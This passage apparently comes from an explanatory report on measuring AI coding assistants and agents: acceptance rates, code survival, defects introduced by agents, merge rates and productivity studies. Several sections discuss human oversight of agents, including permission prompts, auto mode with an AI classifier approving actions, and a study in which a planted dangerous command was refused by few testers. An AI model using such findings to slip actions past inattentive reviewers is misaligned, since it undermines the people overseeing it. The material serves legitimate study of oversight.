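| Only reformatted | 2.6% |
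| Nothing before the data ended | 46.3% |

About a quarter of the lines were removed along with their whole file or in a bulk deletion. These removals usually follow from a decision about a whole feature or module, such as dropping or replacing it, so they are weak evidence of the quality of any particular line. Developers deleted or rewrote about a fifth of the lines in small, local edits.

Local edits are also easier to predict than removal with the file or in bulk. Gurov trained models on up to 196 facts known when a line first appeared, including its content, author and file. Given two lines from the same project, a model correctly predicted which one developers would revise locally first about 71% of the time. For removal with the file or in bulk, accuracy was only about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

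Agent and human code can survive for different lengths of time even when they are equal in quality. If a project uses an agent mainly for experimental features and later drops half of them, the agent's lines will be short-lived even if every one was correct. Its lines will last longer if the project uses it for tests that nobody revisits. The Concordia team found that supervised assistants' lines were more often in test files than human lines were (35.6% compared with 24.1%), and that lines in test files go longer before they are changed.

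*Will It Survive?* similarly found that a simple model using only a file's size and number of recent changes outperformed models using the words in its code at predicting whether developers would modify the file.

Counting only local edits would be a better way to look for faulty code, since it leaves out most decisions about whole features. But as with persistence in the editor, not every local edit is a repair.

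### Defects that survive

Code can also last because nobody has noticed its problems. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in 302,579 commits from Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in 6,299 GitHub repositories. They used static analysis, which checks code for known kinds of problems without running it, on each file before and after the AI's commit. They attributed new problems on the changed lines to the AI, then searched for the same problems in the latest version of the project.

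About 9% of the AI commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Most (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were possible security weaknesses. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

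Of the 464,900 problems that the researchers could follow, 105,364, or 22.7%, were still in the latest version. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. A smaller share of the older problems should remain if the groups differed only in age, but they probably also differ because the tools and the projects using them changed over that time.

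The 22.7% figure is rough. The researchers checked 99 problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. Their program was right about whether a problem remained in 85% of cases. Their reported error rates imply that it marked about 12% of vanished problems as still present. Since most problems had vanished, correcting for these errors would lower the figure to about 16%, although a sample of 99 is too small for a precise correction.

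Some of the other problems may have disappeared without anyone noticing them, because deleting a whole file also removes its problems. Gurov found that lines are often removed this way.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how long problems in human code last, so their figures don't show that problems in AI-written code survive longer. Agent commits did introduce serious security warnings more often, at about 1.5 times the human rate per changed line of source code in the projects that Xia and Miller studied.

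A serious error can last longer than a harmless one. In Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, Devin wrote a function call that used a variable, `cache`, that did not exist at that point. The program would fail whenever it reached that line, but the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. An unused variable that Claude added to another project was harmless, yet it was removed the next day in a commit whose title mentions a "linting error". An automatic check had probably flagged the unused variable, while the Firecrawl error would show up only when someone ran that part of the code.

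In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The resulting error stayed in the project for more than three weeks, so it would not have counted as two-week churn, and neither would the mistake in Firecrawl. The maintainer fixed the error by adding the missing definition elsewhere in the file. The line that had caused the failure stayed as Copilot wrote it, so a survival study would have recorded it as unchanged.

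## What acceptance means when an agent writes the whole change

With ghost text, the developer decides whether to accept each suggestion before it enters the file. A coding agent edits the files itself, and the developer or the employer chooses how often it must stop for approval. A developer who merges an agent's pull request may therefore have had anywhere from one to dozens of chances to refuse the code.

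### One task, several acceptance rates

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a password-reset page. The agent proposes 42 edits, and the developer rejects two. The finished change has 450 new lines. The developer deletes 90 of them and commits the rest, and a colleague merges the pull request. The acceptance rate depends on which of these decisions the tool counts. The second row shows what the tool could record if the developer had approved every edit automatically.

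| Where the decision happens | What the tool counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| At each edit | 40 of 42 edits | 95% |
| In a setting that allows all edits | 42 of 42 edits | 100% |
| At the finished change, before the commit | 360 of 450 lines | 80% |
| At the pull request | 1 of 1 | 100% |

An engineer can accept an agent's edit and later discard it. Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, calculates an "action acceptance rate" for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by dividing the number of accepted actions by the total accepted or rejected. In *Claude Code activity breakdown*, Swarmia warns that an engineer could accept 200 generated lines while producing a ten-line pull request.

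### Acceptance by setting

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users can write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, or turn the prompts off.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and the user would refuse three of them if asked. If the agent asks about every action, the user approves 97%. If the user first writes a rule that allows 80 routine commands, the agent asks about the other 20 and the user approves 17, or 85%. The approval rate falls 12 percentage points with no change in the user's judgement. If the user turns the prompts off, all 100 actions go ahead, including the three the user would have refused. A tool that logs every permitted action as accepted would report 100%, even though the user reviewed none of them.

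An analyst can separate these cases if the log records who or what made each decision. Anthropic's telemetry for Cowork, another of its agents, has a field that shows whether an "accept" came from the configuration, a hook (a script that runs automatically) or the user. The value `user_permanent` presumably marks a standing permission, in which the user approves a kind of action rather than the specific action logged.

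These settings are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. An AI classifier then checks the agent's actions, blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and gives most of the approvals in the session.

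### Lines suggested and lines added

GitHub's reports for companies count code blocks that an agent shows in the chat panel as suggested lines, but they count edits it makes directly in files only as added or deleted lines. In the sample record with 2,342 added lines and no acceptances, the chat panel showed 86 suggested lines, and the user copied or applied five of them. Dividing all the added lines by the suggested lines gives a ratio of about 27 to 1, so the usual calculation no longer works as an acceptance rate.

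Every file edit counts toward the totals, so an agent that writes a 50-line function, deletes it and writes it again would add 100 lines and delete 50, although the project gains only 50.

The counting rules also change between versions. In July 2026, GitHub announced a correction for Copilot's command-line tool in *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports*. Before version 1.0.57, the tool always reported zero suggested lines, and before version 1.0.64, it could count the same edit twice, once as suggested and once as accepted. Versions in between may slightly undercount generated code. A company that upgraded that summer could see suggested lines jump from zero and code generations fall, even if its developers worked as before.

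Anthropic's dashboard for Claude Code lists accepted lines and the suggestion accept rate as usage, and pull requests and lines shipped with Claude Code's help as contributions. Its leaderboard ranks people by usage, which gives developers who want to climb it a reason to run the agent more often, but not to read its code more carefully.

### The share of code that AI writes

Some companies publish the share of their code that AI wrote instead of an acceptance rate. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

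The share of new code written by AI can rise because AI writes more, because people write less, or both. If Google's engineers had kept writing the same amount by hand, a rise from 25% to 75% would mean that the total amount of new code had tripled. If the total had stayed the same, they would be writing a third as much by hand as before.

The 75% figure also leaves out the code that engineers threw away. It could be the same whether they discarded one line in ten or nine in ten. "Approved" can mean that an engineer read every line or only glanced at the code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Pichai called the new way of working "truly agentic", but the figure doesn't separate an agent's work from completions that someone accepted with Tab.

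Comparing companies is even harder. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's repositories. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software vendor JFrog for recording agents' work, points out that this figure and Google's are not the same measurement.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 open-source repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs each session and links it, line by line, to the resulting commits. The agent's share of all committed lines averaged 55.3%.

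Few sessions look like that average. In 25.0% of sessions, people wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining or debugging. In 41.1%, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call "vibe coding". A company-wide share of agent-written code could likewise combine people who write nearly everything themselves with people who write almost nothing.

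### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and suspects that many click without reading. This may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it. If three prompts in 100 deserve refusal, a careful user who refuses those three has the same 97% approval rate as a careless user who refuses three at random.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they are willing to say no. But the gap between the rejection rates for plans and prompts is an imperfect measure of attention, because a plan gives people more to disagree with and most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

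Planting a bad request is a better test, similar to the wrong lines that Hutchison and colleagues showed their students. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

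Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people at different points. Still, a refusal rate this low suggests that most people don't read each prompt closely.

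Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without checking them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among the other respondents was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

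The 61% includes developers who often approved only one of the seven types of action without close review. Someone who quickly approves requests for internet access but studies every destructive command would count. For individual types of action, the share of all respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Quick approval can also be sensible when an action is familiar or harmless.

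Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear of more incidents and to approve more actions. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

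Volume may be part of the problem. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate.

These are self-reports, and people may overstate how carefully they review code. Wu and colleagues recruited 124 of the respondents through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and the other 79 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They did not aim for a representative sample. They also did not ask about lists of pre-approved actions, so two respondents with the same answers may have faced very different numbers of approval prompts.

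### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn runs from the user's request until the agent stops.

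The two trends are compatible because approving and interrupting are different ways of supervising. If an agent goes wrong at step 12 of a 30-step task, a developer who approves each step might notice the mistake and refuse that step. Another developer might let the agent run, watch the output and interrupt at the same point. Both have corrected the agent once, but the approval log records 12 decisions by the first developer and none by the second, who may have watched just as closely.

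Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but some of it probably has other causes. Turns without prompts may run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt them. When Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing context or corrections, but 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most experienced users are also unusual. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day.

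The survey by Wu and colleagues is less reassuring because respondents who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards. This was despite 57% of all respondents saying they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but a lack of interruptions could mean either that the work was going well or that the developer wasn't watching.

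Users also correct agents after a turn ends. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but about 46% of their messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The 46% figure is approximate because a language model classified the messages. That share was about the same whether or not the agent wrote all the code. An acceptance rate would miss these corrections because developers type them into the chat.

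Users are especially likely to interrupt Claude Code when it finishes planning. The command that ends its planning made up 0.1% of its tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. This fits the high rejection rate for plans, and suggests that many developers focus their checking on the moment just before the agent starts editing.

### How much agent code reaches a commit

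An agent's lines are often already in the file when the developer first judges them, so deleting them can be a rejection or a later change of mind. A measure of what reaches the commit therefore combines acceptance with persistence.

Baumann and colleagues calculate it in two ways:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines left when the agent finished

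The code survival rate is measured at the commit, so it does not show how much code survives after merging. In the password-reset example, suppose the agent wrote 600 lines and replaced 150 of them itself, leaving 450, and the developer committed 360. Coding efficiency is 60% (360 of 600) and the code survival rate is 80% (360 of 450), because only coding efficiency counts the lines the agent replaced.

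The two figures across SWE-chat are 59.4% and 65.4%. Most of the loss came from agent code that people chose not to commit, about 30% of everything the agents wrote. Little of it seems to have come back in another form, since 92 of 100 deletions checked by hand did not reappear in the commit at all.

In vibe-coding sessions, coding efficiency was 65.0%, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the difference could reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny. The security results suggest less scrutiny, since static analysis found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in commits that people and agents wrote together. But the two groups may have been building different things, and the scans don't show whether anyone had read the code.

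Coding efficiency in the dataset rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 version to 59.4% by September. This is not good evidence that agents improved, because the number of repositories in the dataset more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Both versions probably overstate how much code people keep. The logging tool saves a session when the developer commits, so it omits sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely. If those sessions had added 10% more code, coding efficiency would be 54.0% instead of 59.4%. The sample consists of volunteers working in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

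### Merge rates

The last decision on an agent's change is whether to merge it, and public repositories record that decision. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that projects had merged 65.0% of agents' fix-related pull requests. Rates ranged from 42.4% for Copilot to 81.6% for Codex.

The denominator matters here too. Of Copilot's 1,993 pull requests, 435 were still open. Leaving them out raises its merge rate to 54.2%.

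A bigger difficulty is that projects differ in how readily they merge any change. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers changes to the files that configure servers and networks, separates agent pull requests that disclosed the agent's involvement from "silent" ones that did not.

| Author | Merge rate | Difference from human pull requests in the same repository |
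|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.9% | – |
| Silent agent | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agent | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall, but a lower one than people within the same repository. This can happen if they work mostly in projects that accept most pull requests. Suppose one project merges 95% of human and 91% of agent pull requests, and a stricter one merges 60% and 56%. If 90% of the agents' pull requests go to the first project, but only half of the human ones do, the overall merge rates are 87.5% for agents and 77.5% for people.

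A rejection may have little to do with the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an inspection of 717 closed agent pull requests that found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections. A merge may also depend partly on human work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) notes that reviewers sometimes add their own commits to an agent's pull request before merging it, and concludes that whether pull requests are merged or rejected is not enough on its own to assess an agent.

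### Review times and who reviews

Projects tend to merge agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but studies disagree on how much faster. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' pull requests merged several times faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that every agent's pull requests merged faster on average, but the difference was small and statistically significant only for Copilot and Codex.

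The second study suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and more focused. That doesn't fit the infrastructure data, where the median human pull request had 71 lines and the agents' medians were 247 and 302.

Another possible explanation is that fewer people review agents' pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of them, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable share for human pull requests was 21.5%. That developer may have read the code during the session, before the pull request existed, and then merged it within a minute. Time to merge, like time to accept, can therefore exclude much of the time spent reading the code.

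Agents' pull requests get independent review more often than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests.

It is also unclear whether agents' pull requests get more discussion than human ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that they get less, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Comments from automated tools can inflate such counts, and some reviewers are now AI systems. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45.20% of agents' pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68.37% of those that only people had reviewed. Maintainers may not review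 changes they don't want, so the gap doesn't show that human review makes code more likely to be merged.

Developers can manually review an entire AI-generated change and still not fully understand it. In a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits if human review looks inadequate.

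## What acceptance and persistence say about productivity

Vendors and managers often read a high acceptance rate as a sign that a tool makes developers more productive. The statistical support for this reading came from GitHub's 2022 study of Copilot, in which Ziegler and colleagues measured productivity by asking users how they felt about the tool. They believed it was the first study to show a clear link between usage data from a code suggestion tool and developers' productivity or happiness.

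### Twelve statements and one score

The 2,047 Copilot users in the study rated 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Other statements were about finishing tasks faster, feeling less frustrated, learning from the suggestions and writing better code. The researchers averaged each person's answers into one score, which they call a rough proxy for productivity, and compared it with dozens of usage measures.

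| Usage measure | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 |
| Accepted suggestions per active hour | 0.21 |
| Accepted characters per active hour | 0.16 |
| Total accepted suggestions | 0.11 |
| Total shown suggestions | 0.01 |

The acceptance rate had the highest correlation of all the measures, but 0.24 is still low. The acceptance rate explains only about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). If both measures follow a bell curve, the user with the higher acceptance rate in a randomly chosen pair also has the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

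Combining measures explains little more of the variation in scores. The most useful addition, the number of suggestions shown per hour, raised the explained share only from about 5.9% to 6.2%, by the paper's figures. Programming language accounts for only 17% of the explained part, so the link between acceptance and scores doesn't come mainly from Copilot working better in some languages.

Ziegler and colleagues think acceptance matters because a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the developer rewrites it. They compare using Copilot to a conversation with a chatbot, in which each edit becomes part of the next prompt. Their explanation fits the weaker result for accepted characters, because a good starting point can be short.

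A simpler explanation is that people who like Copilot accept more of its suggestions and also give it better ratings. All 12 survey statements are about Copilot's effects. Three concern fulfilment, frustration and satisfying work, and only one is about whether the code is better. The score therefore partly measures customer satisfaction, which the survey can't separate from productivity.

### Two ways to count persistence

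Depending on the denominator, persistence seems to predict the score either almost as well as acceptance does or not at all. This table shows the correlations for accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged.

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged, as a share of shown suggestions | Unchanged, as a share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 2 minutes | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 5 minutes | 0.19 | 0.02 |
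| 10 minutes | 0.17 | 0.00 |

For mostly unchanged suggestions, the correlations are 0.22 to 0.23 per shown suggestion and 0.04 to 0.07 per accepted one.

The difference arises because the per-shown measure contains the acceptance rate:

unchanged ÷ shown = (accepted ÷ shown) × (unchanged ÷ accepted)

Suppose two developers each see 100 suggestions. One accepts 40 and leaves 20 of them unchanged, and the other accepts 10 and leaves eight unchanged. The first developer has higher persistence per suggestion shown (20% versus 8%) but lower persistence per suggestion accepted (50% versus 80%). If the first developer feels more productive, persistence per suggestion shown will appear to predict perceived productivity, even though that developer left a smaller share of accepted suggestions unchanged.

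Counts have the same problem. GitHub's *Research*, a blog post about the study, lists the number of retained suggestions among the measures that correlated with reported productivity. In the paper, that correlation is about 0.1, the same as for the number of accepted suggestions. The two counts are related because a developer who accepts more suggestions has more to retain.

Persistence per accepted suggestion could still be relevant to productivity despite the near-zero figures. Users who edit useful starting points probably feel more productive, and those who repair mistakes probably feel less productive, so the two effects could cancel out.

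### Feeling faster and being faster

Ziegler and colleagues warn that they found only a correlation. They write that a developer whose faulty Tab key accidentally accepted 80% of suggestions would probably not be more productive as a result. They also warn that perceived productivity may differ from actual productivity, citing an experiment in which the 25 participants liked Copilot but it had no measurable effect on how long tasks took.

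GitHub's blog post is less careful. Its full title says that Copilot "helps improve developer productivity", and its introduction says the post will check whether the data proves that developers are more productive. The survey couldn't show that, because it didn't measure finished work or compare Copilot users with people who didn't use it.

The post also reports a "stark difference" in acceptance rates between users who found Copilot most and least useful. Group averages can differ clearly even when individuals overlap a great deal. With a correlation of 0.24, the average acceptance rates of the top and bottom quarters of users would typically differ by about 0.6 standard deviations, so many users in the bottom quarter would have higher acceptance rates than many in the top quarter.

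Developers can also be wrong about whether AI saves them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the developers could use AI for. On those tasks, most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

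Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI, developers took about 119 minutes with it and thought they had taken 80.

One of GitHub's 12 statements was "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and METR's participants might well have agreed with it. The 2022 correlation could still be meaningful, because if everyone overestimates the benefit by the same amount, the people who feel they gain most may still be the ones who do. METR's average doesn't show how developers rank by benefit, and a sample of 16 would be too small to establish that ranking.

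The trial measured something more useful than the amount of code. Other studies had found increases in lines, commits or pull requests, but AI can raise all of these by writing wordier code or splitting work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before deciding whether the developer could use AI. They also note that laboratory experiments had found speedups of 56% and 21%, though on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server.

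The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because it was measured with the tools of February to June 2025. METR (2026) has since published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
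| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals are consistent with no change in speed, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do such tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR therefore considers the data very weak evidence of how much faster developers have become.

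Speed can also increase more than the value of the work does. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported a 3-fold increase in speed but a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important. The researcher might accept every suggestion and keep all the code, so acceptance and persistence would both be high.

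Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

### More code, a smaller rise in finished work

Company data also shows a gap between writing code and finishing work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. Firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at early adopters with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all.

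| After firms adopted | Lines of code added | Commits | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | +12% | +9% | +5% |
| AI agents | +30% | +20% | +23% |

For assistants, only the rise in commits was statistically significant. All three were significant for agents.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program that teams use to track tasks. Firms mark an issue as resolved once its code is in use. Resolved issues rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the change was not statistically significant. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%, so the true increase could be 5% or 10%, but not as large as the 30% rise in code.

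Bigger issues do not seem to explain why firms resolved a similar number of them. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change. They attribute the gap after firms adopted agents to code review, which took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. After developers adopted autocomplete tools such as the original Copilot, lines of code rose by 228%, commits by 36% and software releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

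These increases in code are far larger than in Chen and Stratton's data, partly because Demirer and colleagues measure from the date an individual adopts a tool. A firm's adoption date is a weaker guide to what any one employee does, since some people may hardly use the tool. Some of the increase might also occur because developers adopt AI just as they start a busy new project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

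Their explanation is that code and human work are complements, meaning that extra code is worth little without enough people to review, combine and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work. As a simplified example, suppose code and human work matter equally at one stage of production. Then

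output = (½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *C* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of human work, both set to 1 before AI. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If AI doubles the code and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, and no further increase in code can take it much higher.

Accepted and retained characters measure the amount of code, so they have the same weakness as lines of code. If a new model increases retained characters by 20%, as one of GitHub's did, developers are unlikely to release 20% more software. Releasing more software doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits, either. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months.

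A company can get more from AI as its developers gain experience. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company that had told its developers to double their output. Merged pull requests per person approached double their earlier level only after ten months. A developer's merged pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached 1.5 times the original level with continued use. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact effect is uncertain.

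Reverts and fixes after merging stayed flat at that company, but people had more code to review than they could handle. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports worse results from Faros AI, another vendor of engineering analytics. Across 22,000 developers, Faros found that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. The effect on quality may well differ between companies, for example because some have more capacity for review.

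These studies measure what happens when people or firms adopt AI, not whether developers who accept a larger share of suggestions finish more work. A team with a low acceptance rate could gain more from a few long, useful suggestions than a team with a high rate gains from many trivial ones. A researcher could test the acceptance rate directly by checking whether changes in a team's rate predict changes in how much work it finishes while the tool and its counting rules stay the same.

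### What managers take from the rate

GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics*, a guide for companies, says that a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions "indicates that suggestions are relevant and useful". GitHub also treats a rising rate as a sign of growing trust and value when the number of daily users is steady, although the rate can also rise because fewer suggestions are shown.

The guide recommends that managers assess Copilot's effect on delivery speed by looking at how many pull requests their teams merge and how long merging takes, and that they look for patterns across several measures. It does not recommend the acceptance rate for measuring delivery. Merged pull requests are closer to finished work than accepted suggestions are, but Chen and Stratton's results show that their number can also rise much faster than the number of resolved issues.

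Managers had practical reasons for adopting the acceptance rate. In LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025), Sabrina Farmer, chief technology officer of the software company GitLab, says that companies pay for these tools and want to know how many people use them. Yonatan Arbel of JFrog adds that the rate is easy to collect and that any signal is better than none when a company is just starting out.

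Farmer also values the rate as a way to compare tools on equal terms, but that is hard to defend when one vendor counts a partial acceptance as a full one and another ignores suggestions that disappear quickly. Comparing teams that use the same tool is risky too. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* found that accepted suggestions tended to come from projects with higher past acceptance rates, so differences in acceptance rate between teams may reflect the projects they work on.

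By mid-2025, some engineering leaders were calling the acceptance rate a "vanity metric". Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, told LeadDev that the rate had been useful for finding out whether assistants could solve real problems. Now that they clearly can, she strongly advises against using it as a key signal of productivity. The measurement framework she co-wrote leaves it out and includes weekly active users, time saved per developer, satisfaction and cost. Developers usually estimate the time saved themselves, though, and METR's trial shows how wrong their estimates can be.

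The rate becomes even less useful if managers set targets for it. LeadDev reports that some leaders have set mandates for acceptance rates, and Arbel worries that developers will accept more suggestions just to look productive. If developers accept code they don't want and then delete it, a persistence measure will reveal the problem. But if managers also set a target for persistence, developers have a reason to leave the code in the file.

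### A coarse monitor for one tool

Ziegler and colleagues defend a more limited use of the acceptance rate: broadly monitoring one tool's performance. If the rate falls from 30% to 15% the day after an update, the vendor has good reason to suspect a fault, whether or not the rate tracks productivity. Acceptance logs cost little to collect, arrive quickly and cover people's real work, whereas METR's experiments needed months, paid volunteers and tasks that people were willing to do without AI.

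A weak correlation among individuals matters less when comparing large groups, because individual differences average out. Suppose personal acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and a vendor gives two versions of its model to 10,000 people each. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about a third of a percentage point between the groups, so the vendor could detect a small change in acceptance.

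It is harder to tell whether that change affects productivity. The 2022 survey compared different people at one time and found that users with higher acceptance rates felt somewhat more productive. It did not track whether individuals felt more productive when their own rates rose. Enthusiasm about AI could explain the whole correlation, if enthusiastic people both accept more suggestions and report feeling more productive. In that case, a vendor that raised everyone's rate by two points might not make anyone feel more productive.

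An overall acceptance rate can also hide harm to smaller groups. Suppose 90% of a tool's suggestions are in Python and 10% are in Rust, and developers accept 25% of each. If an update raises the Python rate to 27% and cuts the Rust rate to 15%, the overall rate still rises to 25.8%. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommend checking the rate separately by programming language, editor, location and other groups, and holding back any update that improves the overall rate but makes the tool worse for some groups.

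## Whether fast acceptance means efficient work or rubber-stamping

Some managers and researchers use acceptance logs to judge people as well as tools. Suppose a log shows that a developer pressed Tab 0.8 seconds after a suggestion appeared. A manager might take this as a sign of a skilled developer saving keystrokes or of someone who accepts whatever the tool proposes.

### Three explanations for one log entry

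The argument for efficient work has three premises:

1. The developer had already decided what the next line should be.
2. Comparing a suggestion with a line already in mind takes much less time than reading an unfamiliar one.
3. The suggestion matched, so the developer accepted it.

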